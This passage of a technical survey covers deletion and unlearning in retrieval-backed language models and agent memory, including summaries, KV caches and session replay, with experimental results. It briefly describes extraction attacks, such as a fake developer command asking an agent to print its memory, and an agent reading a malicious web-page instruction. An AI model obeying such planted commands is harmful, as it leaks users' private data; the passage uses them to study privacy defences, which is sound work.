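The person who requests a deletion may care mostly about the fact. Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn't Enough*, point out that systems delete records, while confidentiality rules often forbid particular statements. In their example, a single record lists Alice's workplace, her colleague and her medical condition. If a rule forbids disclosing the condition, the system must not state it, whatever other evidence it can find, but it should still answer questions about the colleague. By this standard, the system fails if it gives a reconstructed answer, even if the database is exactly as it would have been without the deleted row.

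The conflict between this standard and exactness also affects the two remedies that Raeesi and Roed propose. The first is to delete every row whose embedding is close enough to the deleted row's. This would catch the row about the seat of government, but it would also delete rows from unrelated sources, which the counterfactual database would still contain. It could also remove answers to legitimate questions. The second is to store alternative wordings as pointers to one main record, so that deleting the record disables them all. This seems better, because the software identifies rows that state the same fact as it writes them, instead of inferring this from similarity later. But if the pointers combine several sources, the operator still needs to know which source supplied what.

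### Co-LMLM

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of the design whose database contains short passages of text, such as a date or a phrase, so facts do not need to be expressed as an entity, a relation and a value. Each entry links to its source document. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and the software searches the database using the model's hidden state at that marker rather than a query written in words.

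The links to source documents should make it easier to delete everything that came from one document. Deleting every copy of a fact may be harder, because the database has a separate entry for each place where the annotator marked a fact. A birth date that appears in 50 articles could have 50 entries, with no shared label for finding them. The database built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that also covers general web pages has about 2.2 billion.

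Deletion from this database may not be exact either, even apart from the text of the entries. The search index uses product quantization, which compresses embeddings with a set of typical patterns learned from the data. If the deleted entries helped determine those patterns, they still influence the index until someone rebuilds it. With hundreds of millions of entries, one entry's influence would be tiny.

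Feldman and colleagues repeated the earlier result on TOFU. Deleting the forget set's entries gave a forget quality above 0.05 with no loss of utility, while NPO again lost utility. They also turned off retrieval to measure what the weights had retained. On a test of difficult factual questions, their best model's score fell from 21.7%, about the same as GPT-4o mini's, to 0.5%. On questions about obscure people and things, it fell from 50.6% to 17.3%. But an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored only 18.9% on those questions, so the LMLM without its database did almost as well as a model that had been free to memorise. Small models memorise few obscure facts, and both scores may come largely from guessing.

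All of these models are very small. The Co-LMLM models have 135 million and 360 million parameters, and the audit used one model with 382 million. The Llama 3 model from which Deeb and Roger recovered supposedly unlearned facts has 8 billion, about 20 times as many as the largest of these, and is still small by current standards. Larger models generally memorise more from the same text, so a larger LMLM could memorise more of the dates and names that appear outside the masked lookups.

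## Agent memories that have been copied into summaries

Unlike the database in an LMLM, which changes only when somebody edits it, an agent's memory store keeps changing because the agent condenses its own records into summaries and later reads those instead of the originals. Deleting a record may therefore leave the same information in a summary.

### Planted secrets and five ways to delete them

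In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often those other copies reveal a deleted secret. They used chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of conversations spread over several sessions, and planted three secrets in each. Each secret was a "private session token", such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, placed in a randomly chosen user message. There are about 5.6 billion possible tokens, so an agent that produces the right one almost certainly got it from the memory store.

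The researchers had the agent store each history in one of three forms: the user's original messages, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per session. They then tried to extract the tokens by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and sending a fake developer command to print the memory. Before any deletion, these attacks recovered 73% of the tokens from Gemma 3 12B when it stored original messages, 29% when it stored key facts and 27% when it stored single sentences, as summarising often drops the token by chance.

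For the deletion test, they compared five modes:

- leave everything unchanged, as a control
- remove the token from the original messages only, without recomputing their embeddings
- remove it from the original messages, recompute their embeddings and summarise the affected sessions again
- remove it from messages and summaries, recompute all embeddings and drop any entry left empty
- replace it everywhere with "[REDACTED]" and recompute all embeddings.

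When Gemma stored key facts, cleaning only the original messages left the token recoverable in 21% of cases, the same as doing nothing. The figure was 19% for single sentences, and 22% for key facts with GPT-4o-mini. All three modes that also treated the summaries reduced leakage to zero. Xu and colleagues cite the same experiment but report 11% and 10% leakage for summarising again, probably from another version of the paper, so that mode's result is less certain than the other two.

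The deletion test found no leaks, but it used only 50 chat histories. If the true leakage rate were 6%, a test on 50 independent histories would still find no leaks about one time in 20. Chen and colleagues give a confidence interval from 0 to 0, but they computed it by resampling the observed results. Those contained no leaks, so the resamples couldn't contain any either.

Chen and colleagues also counted a leak only if the agent repeated the token verbatim. That works for random tokens, but people usually want to delete facts that can be rephrased. If a summary turned "12 Mill Lane" into "the corner house opposite the mill", a search for the original words would not find it. They acknowledge this limit and leave embeddings and caches for later work.

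Their own results include a case where deletion was clearly not exact, even though measured leakage was zero. When the agent stored only original messages, removing the token from the text reduced leakage to zero. But the store still held the old embeddings, which the software had computed from text that included the token. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered names and places from embeddings left behind in this way.

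### Regenerating, dropping or redacting a summary

Suppose a user's notes include a home address, a preference for evening deliveries and a nut allergy. The agent's summary has room for only two of these facts, so the agent includes the address and the delivery preference. The user then deletes the address.

| Treatment | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual: the user never gave the address | Evening deliveries; nut allergy |
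| Write the summary again from the remaining notes | Evening deliveries; nut allergy |
| Drop the summary | None |
| Insert a redaction marker | [REDACTED]; evening deliveries |

A search for "12 Mill Lane" would find nothing in any row, but only the regenerated summary matches the counterfactual store. Dropping the summary also loses the delivery preference, which nobody asked to delete. The redaction marker reveals that something was deleted, and it takes the place of the nut allergy. Dropping the summary would be exact if the address had been the only note summarized, because the counterfactual store would then have no summary either.

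Regeneration is exact only if, as with merged notes, the model does not see the old summary. The operator must also use the same model, instructions and settings as before, with fresh randomness. If the operator has since replaced the model, the new summary may contain no trace of the address but still differ from the one the old model would have written.

The remaining notes must also be the same as they would have been without the address. This condition fails if another note records that the agent asked whether vans could reach Mill Lane. In Chen and colleagues' test, removing only the token's value could leave a sentence saying that the user had a private token, which a new summary might then repeat.

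A leaked token is strong evidence against exact deletion, provided that no retained record includes it. Finding no leak is much weaker evidence that deletion was exact, as with relearning attacks. A better test compares the agent with one that never received the secret. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) includes such a control, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). But it also uses synthetic secrets and looks for exact strings, so it could miss a paraphrase.

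### Content, behavioural and derivational residue

Residue is whatever information or influence remains after a deletion. Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Content residue is information that can still be read, such as a summary that includes "12 Mill Lane". Behavioural residue affects decisions, as when an agent keeps choosing the parcel depot nearest to Mill Lane although no note explains why. Derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the deleted item from summaries, learned skills or other artifacts.

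Chen and colleagues measured only content residue, and only when the wording survived. *AfterDeleteBench* also tested whether models could rebuild a secret when its components stayed in memory along with a public rule for combining them. All three models often could. When one component was missing, none of them rebuilt the whole secret in the tested cases, but the remaining components were still exposed.

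A secret can sometimes be reconstructed from other messages even when no residue of it remains, just as an LMLM can still find some facts in neighbouring rows. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations. For each secret, they also wrote ordinary messages that together reveal it without stating it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name its owner, and dinner records might name the owner's spouse.

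The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, then tested whether the model could still recover the secret. In one test, the model had to find the answer through the memory system's own search. In the other, it was given all the surviving evidence directly. In a store that searches individual messages, the success rate with normal search fell from 91–95% before deletion to 57–60% afterward. When the model was given the evidence, the rate was still 96–99%.

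The researchers designed the other messages to support the secret independently, so most of this recovery could happen even if deletion were exact. After they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, recovery with the evidence supplied was still between 39% and 76% across the five memory designs.

### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Both summaries and the model's weights can bring deleted content back into the memory store. Suppose an operator has fine-tuned an agent's model on logs that include a home address. If the operator deletes the address only from the memory store, the model may produce it from its weights during a later task, and the agent may save it as a new note. If the operator unlearns it only from the weights, a search can copy the old note back into the context. The model can then use the address again, and later fine-tuning on the new logs could put it back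 into the weights.

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop backflow. Its method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), deletes from the memory store first and then updates the weights.

SBU represents memory as a dependency graph. Each raw memory, summary, reflection or entity is a node, and edges connect each derived node to its sources. Each node also has a reference count, which the software uses to decide whether anything still supports it. When a deletion request arrives, the software

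1. adds the identifiers of the target memories to a block list, so that searches skip them immediately
2. follows the graph to everything derived from those memories
3. marks affected reflections as outdated, lowers the counts of shared entities and removes nodes whose count reaches zero
4. deletes the target memories and their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index once the block list has more than 100 entries.

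The weight update then minimises

L = L_retain + λT² · KL(p_θ ‖ p_random),

where L_retain is the ordinary training loss on retained examples and λ sets the strength of forgetting. On the forgotten examples, p_θ is the model's distribution over next tokens, and p_random is that of a model with random weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart they are, and the temperature T smooths both. The model therefore becomes uncertain about the forgotten examples instead of confidently wrong.

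This is heuristic approximate unlearning. It does not aim to reproduce the behavior of a model that had never trained on a patient's case, because such a model would still answer from general medical knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a store of 2,000 memories. The table gives results for 100 medical exam questions from MedQA. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell whether the model was trained on an example, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

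| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 0.64 |
| Memory deletion only | 86% | 0.62 |
| Weight update only | 74% | 0.58 |
| Both | 73% | 0.55 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the weight update. In a separate test, the agent stored entries, used them to answer questions and then deleted them. Its searches no longer found any of them. But the model still answered 73% of the forgotten MedQA questions correctly. Some of those answers may come from general knowledge, and finding out how many would require a model retrained without the questions.

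The block list can't stop backflow by itself, because it lists the identifiers of old memories, and a fact that the agent writes again gets a new one. *AfterDeleteBench* tests a gate that compares the text instead and blocks the deleted string from returning to memory, though a paraphrase could still pass. The gate also needs to keep some form of the secret to compare against, which a store that had never received the secret would not contain.

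Wang and colleagues also compared SBU with a memory store rebuilt from only the retained data, and this comparison is much closer to a test of exactness. On another medical dataset, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 71.3% with SBU and 72.0% with the rebuilt store, and the attack scores were 0.500 and 0.502. Simply deleting the entries gave an accuracy of 88.3% and an attack score of 0.547.

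The close match is encouraging, but SBU's accuracy varied by about seven points between runs, and very different memories can produce similar averages. The comparison may also be uneven. It covers 100 forgotten questions, but SBU's figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for forgetting 1,000 questions with the full method, which includes the weight update. The rebuilt store used a model with unchanged weights.

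### Whether a shared summary can stay

Wang and colleagues describe two different rules for artifacts with several sources. Their formula removes everything derived from a deleted memory, but the software they describe keeps an artifact if a retained memory also supports it. If the address memory is deleted, the formula would also delete a summary of the address and the nut allergy, even though the note about the allergy remains. The software could keep the whole summary, including the address, because the allergy note still supports it.

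Let f(S) be the content that the agent derives from a set of sources S. If somebody deletes source *a* and the software only lowers the source count, the store still contains f(S). Without *a*, it would have contained f(S ∖ {a}). Keeping the old content is therefore exact only if f(S) and f(S ∖ {a}) have the same distribution, meaning that *a* made no difference to the content.

Some shared artifacts meet this condition. Suppose two notes mention Mill Lane, and the graph's entity for the street contains only its name and a count of 2. Deleting one note lowers the count to 1, the value it would have if only the other note had ever existed. Deleting the second note removes the entity. This works for the same reason as Cao and Yang's subtraction from stored sums.

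A written summary rarely meets the condition, because each source can affect which facts the agent includes and how it phrases them. If the summary includes "12 Mill Lane", lowering its count from 3 to 2 corrects the count but leaves the address in the text. Marking the summary as outdated helps only if the agent rewrites it from the remaining notes.

Reference counting can also treat dependent sources as independent. Suppose the agent asked about parking on Mill Lane because it knew the user's address, and then saved the reply. The reply would count as a second source for the street, although it would not exist if the user had never given the address. Deleting the address would lower the count from two to one, so the store would keep an entity that the counterfactual store would lack. Correcting this requires replay, as with the merged notes described earlier.

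### Finding the right record

None of these methods helps if the software deletes the wrong records or deletes nothing. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, studied what happens when users ask an agent to forget something in ordinary conversation. They put 135 such requests into 50 long invented dialogues and tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. For comparison, they gave some of the models the entire dialogue without a memory system.

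To pass a request, a system had to have stored the information, stop revealing it even under attack, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar new facts. LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, passing two of 135 requests, and most systems passed none. This standard is strict because one wrong answer fails a request, but even on individual questions about the forgotten facts, no memory system handled more than 41% correctly.

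Most requests to forget something never changed the memory store. A simple retrieval system has no way to delete, so it saved "please forget my address" as another message. SimpleMem condenses each batch of messages once and never edits the result. LightMem makes its updates offline, after the conversation. LangMem did delete memories, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address.

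Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, skips the conversation and tests the delete and update commands directly. The benchmark, ForgetEval, has 1,000 cases generated from templates and 385 harder ones. Its template cases cover five tasks:

- replacing an old fact with a new one
- letting a temporary fact such as a one-time code lapse
- forgetting everything about one person but keeping facts about others
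- erasing records by identifier
- following a chain of updates to the latest value.

A case passes if the store's top ten search results include the text that should remain and exclude the text that should be gone. LETHE (a store that Yang wrote) and LangGraph's basic store each passed more than 99% of the template cases, and Mem0 passed 89%. All three passed between 63% and 68% of the harder cases. MemPalace, which is designed to keep everything and has no delete command, passed none.

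Yang then added a language model that chooses which records a command should affect. With the model, LETHE passed 92% of the harder cases and LangGraph's store passed 93%. The table gives pass rates for four of the ten kinds of harder case.

| Kind of case | LETHE | Mem0 | LETHE with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identifiers that start alike, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x | 82% | 31% | 79% |
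| One identifier with different spacing or punctuation | 5% | 47% | 92% |
| One name in two scripts | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| One sentence with two facts, only one of which changes | 0% | 0% | 78% |

LETHE deletes by matching words, so it usually separates similar identifiers but misses the same name in another script. Mem0 deletes by comparing embeddings, so it tends to match names across scripts but confuse similar identifiers. Results also depend on the stage at which a system uses a language model. Systems that use one to tag or extract facts when saving them recognised different spellings of an identifier but failed every case with two similar identifiers.

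Yang's results may somewhat overstate the language model's benefit, because a model from the same family drafted many of the cases. But the benefit was even larger on the handwritten cases, which suggests that shared authorship isn't the main explanation. On 77 cases by outside contributors, the language model raised the pass rate by 12 points on one store and 18 on the other, compared with 28 to 30 points on the full set.

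ForgetEval measures only part of logical deletion, because it checks just what a search returns. A system that hides a record but keeps it in storage gets the same score as one that erases it.

### What delete commands remove in deployed products

The difference between hiding and erasing a record matters in commercial products. In ChatGPT, a detail can remain in a past chat after the user deletes the saved memory made from it. SurrealDB's agent memory has several ways to retire a fact, and its documentation specifies what data remains after each.

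| Operation | Agent's current searches | Searches of the memory at a past date | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | New value only | Old value | Kept |
| Let temporary context expire after seven days | Hidden | Still returned | Kept |
| Forget | Hidden | Hidden | Kept for audits |
| Forget with purge | Removed | Removed | Erased |

The documentation gives no deadline for erasing records that an ordinary forget command has hidden. Even a purge does not remove the system's traces of past decisions, searches and responses, which have their own retention rules. If one of those responses included a home address, the address could remain after the purge. The log entry for the forget command omits the user's query, because a request such as "forget anything about my old job" would reveal part of what the user wanted to delete.

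The forget command can also remove too little or too much. It looks for the people, things and passages closest in meaning to the request and retires a limited number of them, so a broad request may need several calls. Retiring a person or thing also retires all the facts attached to it. An operator can preview how many records a command would affect, but the preview doesn't show which ones.

Another command erases everything stored under one user, team or project, except records that also belong to another team. Those records lose only their link to the erased user, team or project. This protects the other team's access, but it means the user's data may remain in the company's storage.

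When SurrealDB traces a forgotten fact to the summaries made from it, an ordinary forget hides those summaries and a purge deletes them. This is the "drop" treatment, so it also removes information the summaries drew from other sources. A background process may later write new summaries from the remaining facts, which would bring the store closer to the counterfactual.

If the user mentions the old job again in a later conversation, the agent may save it as a new memory. This is consistent with exact deletion because an agent that had never been given that information would save it too. If the user wants the topic to stay deleted, SurrealDB recommends blocking the source or purging again.

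## A running agent that has already read the deleted record

Deleting a record from the memory store, along with every summary made from it, does not change a session in which the agent has already read that record. The text is still in the context window, and the agent may have used it in replies, plans and tool calls. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "execution-state unlearning" for removing an item from a running session. It proves that rerunning the session from the point where the item entered gives an exact result under three assumptions.

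### A session as a sequence of states

An agent's runtime state is everything it carries from one step to the next: the conversation, summaries of older turns, unfinished plans and the KV (key-value) cache. For each token the model has processed, the KV cache stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to draw information from that token when it processes later ones.

Yao and colleagues write the session as

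R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t), for t = 1, …, T,

where R_t is the state after step t and o_t is what the agent receives at that step, such as a user's message, a tool's result or a record from the memory store. F stands for the model and the software around it. The agent's own replies are therefore part of the state, not part of the observations.

Let z be the item to forget and τ the step at which it first enters. Suppose a user gives a delivery assistant their home address at step 22 of a 30-step session, so τ = 22 and T = 30. The counterfactual session has the same observations, except that o₂₂ lacks the address. If R_t^(−z) is the state at step t of the counterfactual session, a procedure is exact when it turns R₃₀ into R₃₀^(−z). For agents that sample their replies, the definition instead requires the distribution of future behaviour to be within ε of the counterfactual distribution. This ε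 is a bound on a distance chosen by the evaluator, not the ε of differential privacy.

The definition covers only one session, so summaries that outlast the session need separate treatment. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such treatment, a repair procedure for memory stores.

### The shared prefix

The real and counterfactual sessions are identical until the address arrives. The proof is by induction. Both sessions start in the same state, so R₀ = R₀^(−z). Now take any step t before τ, and suppose the two states matched after step t − 1. Both sessions receive the same observation at step t, because z has not arrived yet. Therefore

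R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t) = F(R_{t−1}^(−z), o_t^(−z)) = R_t^(−z).

So the states match up to and including step τ − 1. In the example, the state after step 21 is already the counterfactual state for that step.

Restoring that state takes very little work. A token's entry in the KV cache depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can cut the cache at the end of step 21 and the remaining entries are still valid. A checkpoint only needs to store where to cut and which snapshot of the agent's environment to load.

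### Why everything from step 22 counts as tainted

From step 22 on, F reads a state that includes the address. Yao and colleagues draw the session as a graph with an arrow from each item to everything the agent produced after reading it. Every later step reads the whole state, so the graph has a path from the address to every later reply, plan, summary and cache entry.

A tainted item may not include the address, and the address may not have changed it. If the agent reports the weather at step 26, it would probably have given the same report without reading the address. But nobody can certify this without a way to trace which parts of the state the model used for each token. The lemma assumes that no such method is available, so only the output of the first 21 steps can be certified as clean.

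Deleting the visible text is not enough, because the cache can still hold information from it. Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *KVEraser* (2026) that the cached values for each token depend on all the text before it. If the agent wrote "I'll book it for six" after reading the address, the cached values for those words may carry information about Mill Lane, although the words themselves do not. When Yao and colleagues removed only the forgotten item's own part of the cache, the item still leaked in up to 93% of sessions. The gap also corrupted the rest of the cache, so the agent's actions ended up further from the counterfactual than if nothing had been removed.

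Li and colleagues approximate exact recomputation with less compute by training a small adapter to produce replacement cache entries for the deleted passage. These entries counteract the passage's influence on what follows. As contexts grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time to erase a passage rose by 29.6%, whereas the time for exact recomputation rose 17.6-fold. On tasks like those in its training, the method nearly matched recomputation. But it leaves the later cache entries unchanged, and nothing limits how much somebody could extract from them, so it is the cache equivalent of heuristic approximate unlearning.

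### The replay theorem

To reach the counterfactual final state, the software restores the state after step 21, removes the address from the observation at step 22, and runs F again for steps 22 to 30. Yao and colleagues prove that the result equals R_T^(−z) if three assumptions hold:

1. Decoding is deterministic, or the software reuses the same random choices.
2. Every observation in the replay is the one the counterfactual agent would have received.
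3. The agent has made no permanent change to the outside world since step τ, so the software can restore the environment from a snapshot.

The proof continues the earlier induction. After step 21, the replayed state equals the counterfactual one. At each later step, both runs apply the same F to equal states and equal observations, so their next states are also equal. The observations are equal by the second assumption, and the third makes the results of the agent's tools reproducible.

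### Nine steps instead of thirty

Replay runs F once for each step from τ to T, or T − τ + 1 times. In the example, replay takes 30 − 22 + 1 = 9 steps, while a full reset, which reruns the whole session without the address, takes 30. If the user had given the address at step 3, replay would take 28 steps, only two fewer than a full reset.

An exact method that can only read stored states or run F cannot do better in the worst case. If the address changed every state from step 22 onwards, no stored state after step 21 belongs to the counterfactual session. The method must therefore start from step 21 or earlier and compute each of the nine missing states from the one before.

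When several records are deleted at once, the replay has to start from the step where the agent first read any of them. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculates the average amount of replay for the equivalent problem in model training. If m deleted records entered a session of T steps at random points, the expected share of the session to replay is m(T + 1) / ((m + 1)T). For a 30-step session, that is about 52% for one record and 78%, or roughly 23 steps, for three.

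The bound also depends on F reading the whole state at every step. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) presents a language model that does not do this. It encodes each block of text separately, and a second component reads the encoded blocks when it generates text. Deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded it, and no other block needs recomputing. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next word about as accurately as a standard transformer. But if the agent wrote a reply after reading the address, and a later block holds that reply, it stays in memory even if it repeats the address.

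### The comparison with SISA

Yao and colleagues call replay the runtime counterpart of SISA, except that the order of events provides the boundary without extra work. The comparison fits SISA's slices well because retraining there also resumes from the last clean checkpoint. Bourtoule and colleagues note that each training update reflects all the updates before it. Everything from step 22 onwards is tainted for the same reason.

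An agent has a single continuous state, so its session resembles SISA with only one shard. Deleting an address that the agent read at step 1 requires rerunning the whole session. The separately encoded blocks in Wang and Liu's model are closer to SISA's isolated shards.

Training data also does not depend on the model's outputs, so when an operator retrains a shard, the remaining records are the same as before. In a conversation, however, the user's message at step 23 may answer something the agent wrote at step 22.

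Both methods can fail when the deletion request depends on earlier random choices, as Gupta and colleagues showed for SISA. Suppose an agent randomly adopts a chatty tone early in half of its sessions, and only users in those sessions later ask it to forget something. Replay keeps the first 21 steps, so every replayed session would start out chatty, whereas only half would after a full reset with fresh randomness.

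Abdullah X's method for model training is a closer match. It records the order of the training data, the random seeds and the learning rates. After a deletion, it repeats the training from an earlier checkpoint with the deleted examples' contribution set to zero. The same induction proves that this is exact. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every weight matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The deletion covered a random 5% of the data, so the replay had to start at the beginning and took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

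Abdullah X also found that leaving a blank in place of each deleted example gives different weights from closing the gaps, even though the remaining data are the same. Similarly, for an agent, cutting only "12 Mill Lane" from the message "My home address is 12 Mill Lane" makes it look as if the user started to give an address, while cutting the whole message makes it look as if the user never mentioned one.

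### Tests on three agent benchmarks

Yao and colleagues tested replay on 280 scripted sessions. In 100 sessions from LongMemEval, personal facts entered from the memory store, and in 100 from ToolSandbox, identifiers entered through a tool's output. The other 80 came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that handle email, banking and travel. The agent then used the item in an answer and, depending on the benchmark, in a summary or a plan. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

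The table shows the share of sessions in which the item then leaked into the agent's answer, tool calls or memory writes. The distance column measures how far the agent's actions differ from those after a full reset, where 0 means no difference.

| Treatment | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Distance | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
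| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source, keep derived text | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and all derived text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Rebuild from a redacted transcript | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Full reset with cached prefix | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 202 |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 133 |

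Deleting the memory record had no effect on leakage. In ToolSandbox, 98% of these leaks were in tool arguments that determine where something goes, so the agent was still acting on the deleted item. Removing the source and everything derived from it stopped the leaks, but the agent then lacked answers and plans that the counterfactual agent would have had.

Telling the agent to forget an item seems to work on AgentDojo only because the final task there never needed the item. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the agent with six kinds of question, including a direct question, a request to list what it knew and a sentence to complete. At least one of them recovered the item in every session on all three benchmarks. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget recovered the item in 87% to 100% of sessions. The instruction may have made this easier because it repeated the item after the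 word "forget".

After replay, none of the six questions recovered anything. The test covered only 30 sessions per benchmark, so the result alone cannot rule out a true leakage rate of nearly 10% on any one benchmark. The replay theorem is stronger evidence, because the scripted sessions satisfy its assumptions and the experiment mostly checks that the software works as intended.

Two other model families, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, gave similar results. Removing only the source still left leaks in 84% to 100% of sessions, and replay left none.

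### Where the ninefold saving comes from

Replay recomputed about a ninth as many tokens as a full reset, but ordinary caching accounts for most of that saving. Many servers reuse the cache when two texts begin identically, and a full reset on such a server recomputed only 202 tokens. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, replay's saving over a full reset was smaller, between 2.9 and 4.3 times.

The further reduction from 202 to 133 came from turns that the item did not affect, which made up half of the 12 turns after it entered each test session. For those turns, replay fed the agent's old replies back into the model instead of generating them again. Doing this safely requires knowing which replies would have been the same without the item, and the taint argument assumes that nobody can certify this. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the saving depends on extra information. When every later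 turn depended on the item, replay saved nothing over the cached reset.

When that information is available, replay can save a lot of time, because a model reads existing text in parallel but generates new text one token at a time. When none of the later turns depended on the item, replay typically took 3 to 4 seconds, while a full reset took about 12. Caching the prefix alone made the reset only about 1% faster.

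### A preference the agent never mentions

Another experiment by Yao and colleagues directly measures what Xu and colleagues call behavioural residue. A user gave a reason to avoid one of two nearly identical providers and later withdrew it. The agent then chose between the two in 30 scenarios, with the options in both orders. After a full reset, it avoided the provider 32% of the time. It avoided the provider 100% of the time when Yao and colleagues deleted the memory record, told it to forget or rebuilt the session from a redacted transcript, and 80% of the time when they removed only the source message. Replay reduced avoidance to 32%. The agent never stated the withdrawn reason in any of these cases, so a search for leaked text would have rated every method a success. Redaction failed because the agent had paraphrased the preference in its own notes. When Yao and colleagues also redacted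 the provider's name, avoidance fell to 35% in the rebuilt session but stayed at 80% with source removal, which keeps the agent's notes.

### Evidence that the replayed agent matches

With the same random seeds, the replayed agent's output matched the fully reset agent's token for token in all 450 samples. Output from the session rebuilt from a redacted transcript matched in about 1% of them.

Matching seeds requires deterministic computation, which isn't automatic. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, the same request can produce different answers on a shared server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes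 a server mode that removes this effect and lets each request fix its own seed. This mode makes the model about 34% slower on average.

Replay can be exact in the usual sense without reusing the same random seeds. If steps 22 to 30 use fresh randomness, the deletion request did not depend on earlier random choices, and the other assumptions hold, the replayed session is a fair sample of the sessions that could have happened without the address.

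Yao and colleagues also compared the two agents with independent seeds and found no statistically detectable difference on four measures of wording and tool choice. The same test detected a difference for the rebuilt session, so it can find large differences, but it could miss smaller ones. If two agents each ran 90 separate sessions, and one picked the right tool in 50% of them and the other in 60%, a standard test would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time.

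Showing that two agents are equivalent requires a different test, in which researchers choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Yao and colleagues leave this test for future work. The 450 identical outputs and the proof support exactness much better than the independent-seed comparison does, but those outputs and the proof apply only when the three assumptions hold.

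### User messages that would have been different

The second assumption fails easily in conversation. Suppose the user gives the address at step 22 and the agent asks whether vans can reach Mill Lane. At step 23 the user replies, "Only after six, and they should park by the mill." In the replay, the agent has no address, so at step 22 it asks where to deliver. It then receives the recorded reply about the mill, which does not answer its question and reveals roughly where the user lives.

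Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay does not account for user messages that would have been different without the deleted item. Their experiments could not measure this problem because the reference session used the same script without the item, so the user's messages were the same in both sessions.

*Forget Unlearning* gives a small example of the same problem in training. Suppose a "model" is the sum of its data, which are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. People see the sum, and if it is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first dataset sums to −1, so only the 2 remains and the retrained model is 2. The second sums to 1, so only the −2 remains and the retrained model is −2. The result reveals whether one of the deleted numbers was −1 or 1, although retraining used neither. Like the reply about the mill,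 the remaining data carry information about the deleted number, because other people's deletion requests depended on a sum that included it.

Methods that claim exact deletion from a session therefore use different counterfactuals:

| Method | Agent's later replies | User's later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the cache, as in Li and colleagues' exact baseline | Kept | Kept |
| Deleting an encoded block, as in Wang and Liu | Kept | Kept |
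| Replay, as in Yao and colleagues | Generated again | Kept |
| Never having given the address | Could differ | Could differ |

Deletion-as-control, the standard from Cohen and colleagues, also leaves other people's messages unchanged. But it removes everything that came from the person who asked for deletion, which would include the reply about the mill.

A smaller mismatch within the method is that the formal definition removes the item only at step τ, while the software also removes it from every later observation. If the user repeats the address at step 27, only the software would remove it. The user presumably wants it removed everywhere, but the theorem applies to that only if the definition is changed to match.

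Replay works much better for long stretches of work without human input. Yao and colleagues consider an agent that silently reads a malicious instruction on a web page, which a detector flags some steps later. If nobody wrote to the agent in between, there are no human replies that might no longer fit the agent's new output.

An operator can avoid the problem by returning to step 21 and stopping there. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* documents a feature of its agent software that does this by undoing a chosen request and every later one, without replaying any of them. By the shared-prefix lemma, the restored session state is the correct counterfactual state for step 21, but the user loses the later work. The feature also keeps the undone requests in a log and does not revert information saved for the user rather than the session, so the home address remains if the agent saved it there.

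### Actions the agent has already taken

Replay cannot undo an email or a parcel that the agent has already sent. If the agent booked a courier to Mill Lane at step 25, the third assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies.

Current products have this limit even for less drastic changes. Anthropic states that the rewind function in Claude Code, its programming agent, undoes edits made with the agent's own editing tools but not file changes made by commands the agent ran. Google leaves developers to restore any outside system that their agent has changed.

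Rerunning steps can also repeat an action. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank and then restored the agent to a point before the payment. It paid again in all 10 trials, whereas none of the 10 runs without a restore paid twice. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, but the restored agent had generated a new one. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an action happens only once.

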